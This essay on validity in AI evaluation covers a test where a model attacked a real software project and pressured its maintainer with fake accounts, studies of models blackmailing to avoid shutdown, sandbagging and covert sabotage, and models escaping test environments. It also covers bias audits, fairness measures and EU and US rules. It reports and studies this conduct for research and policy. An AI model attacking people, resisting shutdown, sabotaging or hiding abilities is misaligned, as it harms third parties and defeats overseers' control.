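The UK AI Security Institute had an unusual chance to study this question after one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test of its hacking ability. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and the testers had turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks.

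An obvious defence of the model is that it thought the whole situation was an exercise. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute reported in October that it had replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. The model might not have believed this, so the result weakens the defence but does not rule it out. When the institute asked separately about the attack, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

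The model's statements about the action were therefore a poor guide to what it did, much as the written reasoning in the hiring study was a poor guide to the decisions. Asking a model whether it would do something wrong measures its judgement of the action, which is useful to know but may not predict its behaviour. The replay covered only one scenario, so it cannot show how often models' statements and actions differ in this way.

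Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also stated more often that the model was being tested. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the lower attack rate could come from better behaviour or from recognising the test more often.

This problem gives frontier-risk evaluators their own reason to want realistic tests. They can still remove safeguards and choose extreme situations, but the situation has to be convincing to the model. However, a realistic test can involve people who have not agreed to take part, as the July test did when it reached a real project and its maintainer. A sealed simulation would have protected them but given the model more clues that nothing in it was real.

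## Who is sampled, and who decides what counts as harm

Even a realistic test involves only some people and counts only some outcomes as harmful. Someone testing face-analysis software must choose whose faces to include, and someone testing whether a model helps with pathogens must decide whether to recruit students or virologists. Both must also define success or harm, and others may not accept their definition.

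### The people an average hides

In 2017, several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first checked who appeared in two existing sets of test photographs. In one, a US government benchmark called IJB-A, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. They therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

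The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Breaking the results down by gender or skin type alone would have hidden how often the software misclassified darker-skinned women. IBM's software misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of people with darker skin, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Face++ classified almost every darker-skinned man correctly, so nearly all its errors on people with darker skin were on women.

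The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. If each group's error rate stayed the same but IBM's software were tested on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12.1%. A company could halve its reported error rate by testing on different people, without improving the software for anyone.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits alone, which were of high quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and nobody else.

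They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published the companies' names two months later. All three companies soon released new versions. A repeat of the audit in August 2018 found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon, which only the second audit covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Nobody had measured Amazon's earlier error rate, so the comparison can't show how much of the other companies' improvement came from the audit.

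IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the repeat audit. The company had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. This may be reasonable if customers ignore less confident answers, but it is misleading if they use every answer.

The audit was narrow. It used two gender categories, which the researchers assigned from names, titles and appearance, and it did not test whether software could identify a particular person. Fixing the error it measured did not fix the related error in identifying people. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on that task and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

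### Novices, experts and state-backed teams

Few would-be attackers volunteer for a study, so frontier-risk evaluators have to recruit substitutes for the people they worry about, and they disagree about whom to choose. The laboratory trial with 153 participants used novices and found no large effect of AI on whether they finished the work. Some people who work on biosecurity think novices were the wrong choice.

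They argue that a better model helps experts first, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A company that waits for novices to succeed might therefore release several models that already help experts. Past attackers often had training too. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Someone with partial expertise may lack only one piece of knowledge, which a model could supply.

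The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. The United States has about 300 million people, so about 300 would be willing. Only about 200,000 Americans have a doctorate in biology, so the expected number of willing experts is 0.2. If a successful attack does the same harm whoever carries it out, AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success 1,500 times as much as a novice's to add the same risk. For instance, a gain of 30 percentage points for each expert would add as much risk as 0.02 percentage points for each novice.

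No practical trial could detect a gain of 0.02 points, so by this argument, a trial that finds no effect on novices is less reassuring. But the argument depends on made-up numbers. Experts may be more or less willing than other people to attack, and their attacks may do more harm. The actual gain for novices could also be zero, if they fail at some step that no model can help them with.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if novices eventually account for most of the risk, testing experts could give an earlier warning. But it would not show how long the gap between experts and novices will last, so evaluators would still need to test novices from time to time.

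Experts are harder to test because they differ so much. Suppose a junior researcher needs ten hours for a task without AI and six with it, while a professor needs five hours without AI and three with it. AI cuts each person's time by 40%. But if only the junior researcher gets AI, the study compares six hours with five, and AI seems to slow people down. A large random sample would even out such differences, but few studies can recruit that many experts. Each expert could instead do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. This compares people with themselves, though the two tasks have to be equally hard, and what someone learns in one may help with the other.

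State-backed teams are even harder to reproduce in a trial. They may have their own specialists and laboratories, so a model might help them less. But they could also steal a model or retrain one that anyone can download, and a trial with an ordinary chatbot would not measure what they could do with it. Evaluators can retrain a model to imitate such a team, but they have to choose how much computing time, data and expertise to allow. Their result describes a team with those resources, and a better-funded team could get more out of the same model.

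A single figure for "uplift" would hide these differences, much as an overall error rate hid the results for darker-skinned women. Anthropic's current threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, who fall between the novices in the trial and the experts the trial's critics want to test. If evaluators reported results separately for each kind of attacker, readers could see which attackers a conclusion covers.

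### What counts as erasure

People disagree about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype, partly because some object to false beliefs about a group, while others object to judging individuals by their group. Until recently, researchers usually settled such questions on their own.

Erasure is a similarly disputed concept. Emily Corvi and colleagues defined it as speech that disempowers a social group by treating people as more alike than they are, and so strengthens a harmful social hierarchy. They listed 12 patterns for evaluators to look for, such as denying that a group has suffered or treating two groups as the same.

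In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people in New York to examine this definition in six two-hour workshops. Before the researchers used the word "erasure", the participants gave examples from their own lives. They then proposed definitions and sorted sentences into erasure, other harmful speech and harmless speech. They read the researchers' definition only after these exercises, and discussed what it left out.

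They mostly agreed with it but disputed some of its boundaries. Many thought "No straight people are allowed here" was harmful but not erasure, because straight people are not a disadvantaged group. They also judged that limiting an event to women was not erasure, but that telling trans women to stop "invading" a women's event was, because it denied that they were women. Some thought a company's chatbot should be held to a stricter standard than an individual speaker.

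The participants also described four kinds of erasure that the definition mostly missed:

- **Controlling the narrative.** Leaving out or compressing information can give a false picture even if every sentence is true.
- **Patterns across many replies.** A chatbot might write about a heterosexual couple every time someone asks for a love story.
- **Missing credit.** One participant described companies that repackaged the Chinese game of mahjong for white customers as an original creation.
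- **Dismissive labels.** Calling someone an "anti-vaxxer" or a "conspiracy theorist" can end a discussion before anyone hears what they have to say.

If a chatbot writes 100 love stories and every couple is heterosexual, a test that scores each story separately will miss the pattern, however accurate the scoring is. In Chouldechova and colleagues' template, the instance would have to be a set of stories instead of a single one.

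Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding missing credit to the definition, but they are more cautious about dismissive labels, which usually describe political views rather than disadvantaged groups. Researchers who consult people need not accept every suggestion, and in this study the researchers made the final decisions. Participants also tended to approve whatever the researchers showed them. For instance, none had given an example of someone calling for a group's exclusion, but they agreed that it was erasure once they saw it on the list.

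Seventeen of the 23 workshop participants were aged 25 to 34, only three identified as Black, and the group leaned liberal, which matters because the concept is political. The researchers did not build a test from the revised definition, so nobody knows whether the workshops would improve measurement. The workshops did reveal omissions that the original researchers had missed, and they cost $75 per participant plus the researchers' time.

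### Fairness as equal chances

Another approach is to make every definition of fairness state the same few assumptions. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, do this with a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. An evaluator has to specify three things:

- *b*, the benefit or harm that someone gets from the system, such as the quality of its medical advice.
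- *d*, the morally decisive factors, which can justify different treatment, such as how ill someone is.
- *s*, the morally arbitrary factors, which can't justify it, such as someone's dialect.

The system is fair if, for every value of *d* and any two groups *s* and *s*′,

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

where *F* is the distribution of benefits or harms. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should face the same chances, whichever group they belong to.

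The condition covers the whole distribution, so equal averages alone don't satisfy it. Suppose speakers of two dialects ask equally serious medical questions. Doctors always rate the advice given to one group 5 out of 10, while the other group gets excellent advice (10) half the time and worthless advice (0) the other half. Both groups average 5, but only the second risks getting worthless advice, so the system is unfair.

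Whether the hospital algorithm is fair depends on the choice of *d*. If *d* is predicted cost, its scores are fair by definition, because patients with the same predicted cost get the same score. If *d* is illness, they are unfair, because Black patients got lower scores than equally ill white patients. The formula doesn't specify which *d* to use, so anyone who calls the algorithm fair has to say which one they mean.

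Truong and colleagues accept that their framework does not settle such moral disagreements. Evaluators could also easily overlook that a chatbot meets the condition if it insults every group equally or erases every culture's contributions equally, so they also need to measure the total harm the system does. And if they count something like school grades as morally decisive, the formula will leave out any unfairness in how people got those grades.

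### What counts as scheming

Frontier-risk researchers usually agree that a pandemic would be a disaster, but some of their concepts, such as scheming, are as hard to define as erasure. Researchers often define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals." In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that many studies of scheming repeat the mistakes of earlier attempts to teach language to apes.

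In the 1960s, a chimpanzee called Washoe began to learn sign language, eventually acquiring 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many took as evidence that she could combine words. But researchers mostly recorded impressive moments and did not ask how often they would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, later analysed video of their sessions. He found that trainers were unintentionally prompting the signs they wanted, and that Nim's longest sequence was a jumble of 16 signs asking for an orange.

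Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerating its findings. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said that the model lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested the website and had used it on the model's behalf.

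In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models could hide their abilities from evaluators. But one would also expect this result from a model that follows instructions, as developers usually want, so the study has poor construct validity as a test for scheming.

Some studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking such results with a less frightening scenario. In a control experiment, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, the shutdown result might show only that it handles conflicting instructions badly.

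The sharpest dispute concerns a study by Anthropic in which models threatened to reveal a man's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Summerfield and colleagues object that the story ruled out other ways for the models to reach their goal. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, agrees in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that his team closed off harmless options until blackmail was the best one left, but he replies that the models could still have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger adds that the team clearly presented the study as a stress test, not as evidence of normal behaviour.

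Whether this defence works depends on the claim. If a company says its model *never* blackmails anyone, a single contrived case refutes the claim, and a control group adds little. If researchers want to show that a model *can* carry out a complicated deception, a clear demonstration may also be enough, provided it could not have happened by chance. But a contrived case is almost no evidence of how often a model will blackmail people in ordinary use. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely such behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

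Summerfield and colleagues object to sentences that attribute beliefs and intentions to models, since a model can play many roles, much as an actor who plays a gangster need not be violent. Some defenders reject this complaint too. They reply that deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver does not believe, so deception is hard to study without such words. And if users nearly always meet the model in the same role, as a helpful assistant, they have good reason to care what this assistant would do, whatever underlies it.

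Summerfield and colleagues do not apply every criticism to every study. They praise one experiment, in which models changed their behaviour to avoid retraining, for its strong control condition. They also say that the risk is serious enough to need better evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) takes a similar position. It warns that experiments may show that models are able to scheme but not that they tend to, and still finds the behaviour worrying.

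The choice of what to count can also reverse the conclusion about a model. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, an online post, describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 that a harmful AI system was about to go into use. The model objected openly in its report in 88% of 60 runs and responded with secret sabotage in the other 12%. A standard program that checked only for secret sabotage missed the open objections, which made the model seem nearly indifferent. The same kind of program had earlier made an OpenAI model appear to be scheming, because the program counted an empty file as a violation before the model had done anything.

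The researchers found both errors only by reading the transcripts. They then built a better classifier and checked it against 35 transcripts labelled by one person, so their categories also rest on very few people's judgement. They regard open objection as principled behaviour. A company that wants its model to carry out a decision without arguing might disagree, just as the workshop participants disagreed with some of the researchers' examples of erasure.

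### Who draws the line for catastrophe

Someone also has to decide how much harm is catastrophic. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. That version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asks why the threshold should be there and not at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and who has the authority to choose it. A company with a risky model could benefit from a higher threshold.

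Other researchers have set different thresholds. Shevlane and colleagues set theirs at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and Saeri and colleagues at a million deaths or $100 billion. If the two halves of each definition are equally bad, a death is worth roughly $100 million in Anthropic's old policy, $10 million for Shevlane and colleagues, and $100,000 for Saeri and colleagues. None of them proposed such an exchange rate, and the figures were only examples. But a thousandfold difference suggests that nobody derived the thresholds from a shared view of how bad these harms are.

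A count of deaths also doesn't show who died. An attack that killed every member of an ethnic group of 900 people would fall below a threshold of thousands of deaths. Fairness researchers would recognise the problem, since a total, like an average, can hide a disaster for a small group.

The old definition also covered only harm that a single AI model directly caused. Kasirzadeh points out that this leaves out damage from several models working together and from indirect effects, such as an arms race or a gradual loss of trust in democratic institutions. Sociotechnical researchers study many of these harms. Counting only direct harm therefore settles part of the dispute between the two communities before anyone runs a test.

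Kasirzadeh proposes that international working groups of AI researchers, economists, ethicists and policymakers justify and review the thresholds. Such groups would be slow and might not agree. But a company has authority only over its own decisions, and when it sets its own threshold, it chooses a level of risk for people who never agreed to it.

### Public questions and secret ones

People can challenge a definition or a test question only if they can see it. Auditors were able to find faults in StereoSet and three similar datasets because the sentences were public. Tests related to weapons may contain similar faults, but publishing the tests could be dangerous. A detailed question about making a pathogen, with its answer, might teach an attacker something, and even a list of topics could show which steps experts consider hardest.

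Publication can also spoil a test, because the questions may end up in a model's training data. Suppose a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly. If it would get a share *a* of the others right, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. With 20% leaked and a true accuracy of 40%, the score is 52%. The higher score makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and fairer than it is on a test for bias. A company that wants to release the model has more reason to accept the second error.

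Evaluators can reduce this conflict by publishing the method and keeping the questions private. Buolamwini and Gebru described how they built their set of portraits, but nobody had given the companies the set itself before the repeat audit. This made it less likely that the companies had tuned their software to those photographs, though they could have built a similar set from the description. Weapons evaluators could likewise publish their definitions, their scoring rules and a few harmless sample questions, but readers would still have to trust that the hidden questions are as good as the samples.

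Outside evaluators can check some of what the public can't see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for these evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading the replies | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low risk |
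| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | Large increases in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Very large increases in ability, or release decisions that depend on the test |

More access can reduce both kinds of mistake. Evaluators who can retrain a model may uncover an ability that would otherwise stay hidden, and those who know how the company ran its own tests can spot an exaggerated result. Evaluators also need time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for scheming, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days.

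An evaluator with greater access could also leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. This seems plausible for a few trusted organisations, but the methods would be much harder to extend to the many people who might want to object to a definition. The access levels are also designed for tests of dangerous abilities. Someone studying erasure may have little use for a model's internal data and may learn more from a large sample of real conversations, which would raise problems of users' privacy.

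Reporting standards help readers who have no access. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a company should disclose about its tests, starting with those for chemical and biological risks. It covers what a test measures, how the company ran it and how the results affected the company's decisions. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. From these disclosures, a reader could notice that a company had tested only novices, or had given its model too little time to answer.

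Even a complete report can't show readers whether a test's hidden questions contain errors, so an outsider has to read the questions too. If that person has signed a confidentiality agreement, the company may be able to stop them from publishing what they find. An agreement would avoid this problem if it protected dangerous details but left reviewers free to say whether the test supports the company's claim.

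## Rules and evaluation plans that ask for both kinds of evidence

The European Union has tried to combine both standards in one document. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. Nine independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Anka Reuel, who has studied how companies report social impacts.

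Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance and lists 21 organisations that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the law.

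### What the European code means by a rigorous test

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require three qualities of the main tests that companies run before release:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, and free of flaws in method. A company can support this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, checks that test questions stayed out of the training data, and figures on how often annotators agreed.
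- External validity: the results are good enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can describe the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is.
- Reproducibility: other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can have outsiders repeat the test, or give the materials to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

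Construct validity is missing from the list. The hospital algorithm would have done well on all three qualities, even though it measured cost instead of medical need. A careful regulator could treat that as a flaw in method, but the code doesn't require companies to define the concept they are testing or to show that the test measures it.

The evidence that the code suggests for external validity is also fairly weak. A company could accurately report that its virology test uses written questions while an attacker would work in a laboratory. Readers would then know about the difference, but not whether the test result holds in a laboratory. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices gives much better evidence, and the code does list such trials among the methods a company can use.

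The rule on elicitation comes closest to combining the two traditions. Evaluators must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and they must also test the model the way the company expects people to use it. For example, they should retrain the model if attackers could do so, and test it with a search engine if the company plans to connect it to one. A report to the AI Office must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when evaluators have fully brought out its abilities.

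However, "expected use" is narrower than what sociotechnical researchers mean by context. The rule's examples are software and tools, so a company could reproduce the right software exactly and test it only on prompts written by its own engineers. The code mentions surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups, but as options among several for gathering background information.

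The code also asks companies to send the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. These examples can reveal absurd questions or careless grading. They would rarely reveal an uncommon failure, since a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in at least one of five examples.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' published practice with the elicitation rule. It noted that, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, cyber tests had flexible limits on how much text the model could produce, and scores in some weapons tests allowed five tries. Both are ways to match an attacker, but they would be poor ways to learn what an ordinary user gets from a single question.

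### Which harms a company has to test for

The code covers systemic risks, which the AI Act defines as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Companies must consider risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Non-discrimination is one of the examples they must draw on, and "discriminatory bias" appears in a list of tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk.

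But Samwald and colleagues single out four risks that every company must analyse for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, although the last includes manipulation that exploits people's protected characteristics, such as ethnicity.

| Question | The four specified risks | Other risks, such as discrimination |
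|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to analyse it? | Always | Only if the company's own review finds that the model poses it as a systemic risk |
| How does the company decide whether the risk is acceptable? | With measurable levels based on the model's capabilities | With such levels, or with other criteria if levels don't suit the risk |
| Do the rules on rigorous testing apply? | Yes | Yes, once the company has identified the risk |

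A company could plausibly leave discrimination out because weak models discriminate too, so the risk may not be specific to advanced capabilities. Another could reasonably include it, because the number of people who use a model is also a consideration under the code, and a small bias in a product with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of harm. Each company decides for itself and describes its reasoning to the AI Office.

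The measurable levels also fit some risks better than others. Other things being equal, a model that can do more biology is more useful to someone making a weapon, but there is no similar reason to expect a more capable model to be more or less biased.

In the drafters' defence, the chapter applies to companies that build models, and EU law deals with many kinds of discrimination where organisations use them. This division makes sense because a hospital, for example, knows its patients better than the company that built the model does. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that certain organisations will have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before they start using them. The Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is taking comments until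 15 January 2027.

The two halves run on different timetables, though. The Commission could enforce the rules for advanced models from 2 August 2026, but the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights begins 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, that a package of amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to that date, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Older equality law applies in the meantime, but it doesn't specify how to test a chatbot.

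The code covers harm to particular people more fully after it has happened than before. A company that learns its model was involved in a death must report it within 10 days. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The report must name the victim or the affected group. These reports are useful evidence about real use, but many people never find out that a model treated them worse than someone else.

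### Models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one

A company can skip some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that has been through the full assessment or one that was on the market before July 2025. The company must know enough about the reference model and have no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

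1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company must still run its own tests, but for that risk it doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. Companies don't have to publish a summary of their assessment for models that qualify.

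For weapons, the reasoning is mostly sound, since a model that helps attackers no more than one they can already use adds little danger. But the comparison depends on testers putting the same effort into both models. The code allows quick, "light-weight" benchmarks for this comparison, and a model that recognises the test or refuses to answer could score lower than the reference without being less capable. Small increases could also add up if a company compares each model with the one just before it. The code calls for a wide safety margin where such uncertainty exists.

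The second condition is much harder to apply to discrimination because it assumes that a high score means danger. On BBQ, the benchmark for social bias, high accuracy is good, so a more biased model could score lower and pass the condition as written. The third condition should catch such a model if the company knows about the bias, and companies are supposed to interpret the code's rules in light of their purpose. Choosing a different benchmark wouldn't remove the problem, because in the study by Guey and colleagues, the leading bias tests ranked models no more consistently than chance.

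The exemption also removes the outside check in the cases where the company's own comparison matters most. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a second exemption, which lets a company proceed without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. The code then requires the company to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

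### Enforcement so far

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most advanced models got additional questions.

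OpenAI confirmed that in July two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' evaluation results itself, because the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare.

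The rules on testing have not changed in the meantime. The European Commission's page showed no amendment in September 2026. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the existing commitment on who inside a company must oversee, manage, monitor and check its handling of risk.

### An American pilot with three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine both kinds of evidence in one evaluation. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests the same application at three levels. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms that the application can do what its makers claim, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it normally.

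Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, with spoilers standing in for private or dangerous information. Another had to plan meals that respected a user's diet, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A third had to plan trips without inventing facts, which stood in for the risk of confident false statements.

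Seven annotators marked 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the annotations and questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The table shows the three examples that NIST (2025) published.

| Test | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
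| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task. But for each application, a different kind of test produced the most worrying result. The television guide's highest score came from ordinary use, so someone who had only attacked it would have missed that score. This supports running all three kinds of test, but only weakly, because each kind used different questions and the model tests consisted of three to eight prompts.

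In each example, the overall score equals the highest of the three, so averaging can't hide a bad result in one test. But a lower score can get worse without raising the overall score. Suppose the makers of the meal planner cut its model-testing score from 6.30 to 4 but raise its field-testing score from 2.80 to 3.9 in the process. The overall score would improve from 6.30 to 4, although ordinary users would be worse off.

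The pilot's results also depended heavily on the judges. Of the individual annotations that gave a definite answer, 29% recorded that an application had broken its rules, compared with 18% in a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated. The two sets may differ in other ways, so calibration may not explain the whole gap. Users and annotators could also disagree. In field tests, users gave the television guide a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. This may be partly because an application also broke the rules if it withheld information it was allowed to give.

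Counting both errors was one of the pilot's best features. Its weakest point is the link between its tasks and the harms they represent. A person who tricks a chatbot into revealing how a series ends needs no training in biology and has no reason to spend months trying. NIST designed field testing partly to show whom an application helps or harms, but it does not break down its example scores by group.

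ARIA has moved slowly since, and in June 2026 NIST's page for the programme still referred only to the pilot. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki on the need for both general and context-specific evaluation, and reports that later rounds would let agencies or industries adjust the scores to the risks they tolerate. The programme does not certify products. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a separate ARIA exercise in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The results were still unpublished when the article appeared.

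Google DeepMind had combined the work differently, by sharing methods and expertise. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Laura Weidinger and colleagues concluded from testing the company's own models that similar methods and institutions are useful for both established and emerging harms. They urged the communities studying these harms not to work separately. The paper is a company's account of its own practice, and it supports sharing methods rather than using one result for both purposes.

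### Stating the claim before asking for access

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Companies have now promised them more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside a company with the same access as employees. Apollo says that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

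It gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the first two reasons hold regardless of who does the evaluation.

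They are also sociotechnical reasons, because Apollo wants to examine the people and rules around a model, much as a hospital researcher would examine how doctors respond to an algorithm's scores. The people are different, however. An evaluator inside an AI company can observe its engineers but will not see a patient misunderstand an answer.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will lead to meaningful oversight. An evaluator who can read every log in a company still has to decide which claim the logs support. Greater access makes some claims easier to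 test but can also make a vague report look more authoritative.

OpenAI recommends that a report state which claim the test was designed to examine and what evidence there is that the result is valid. It distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model could plausibly do something, that its safeguards withstand attack, and that one model does better or worse than another under the same conditions. A claim about how often real users come to harm doesn't fit easily into any of them. Batalis suggests asking two simpler questions that cover every case, which are what someone measured and which claims the measurement supports.

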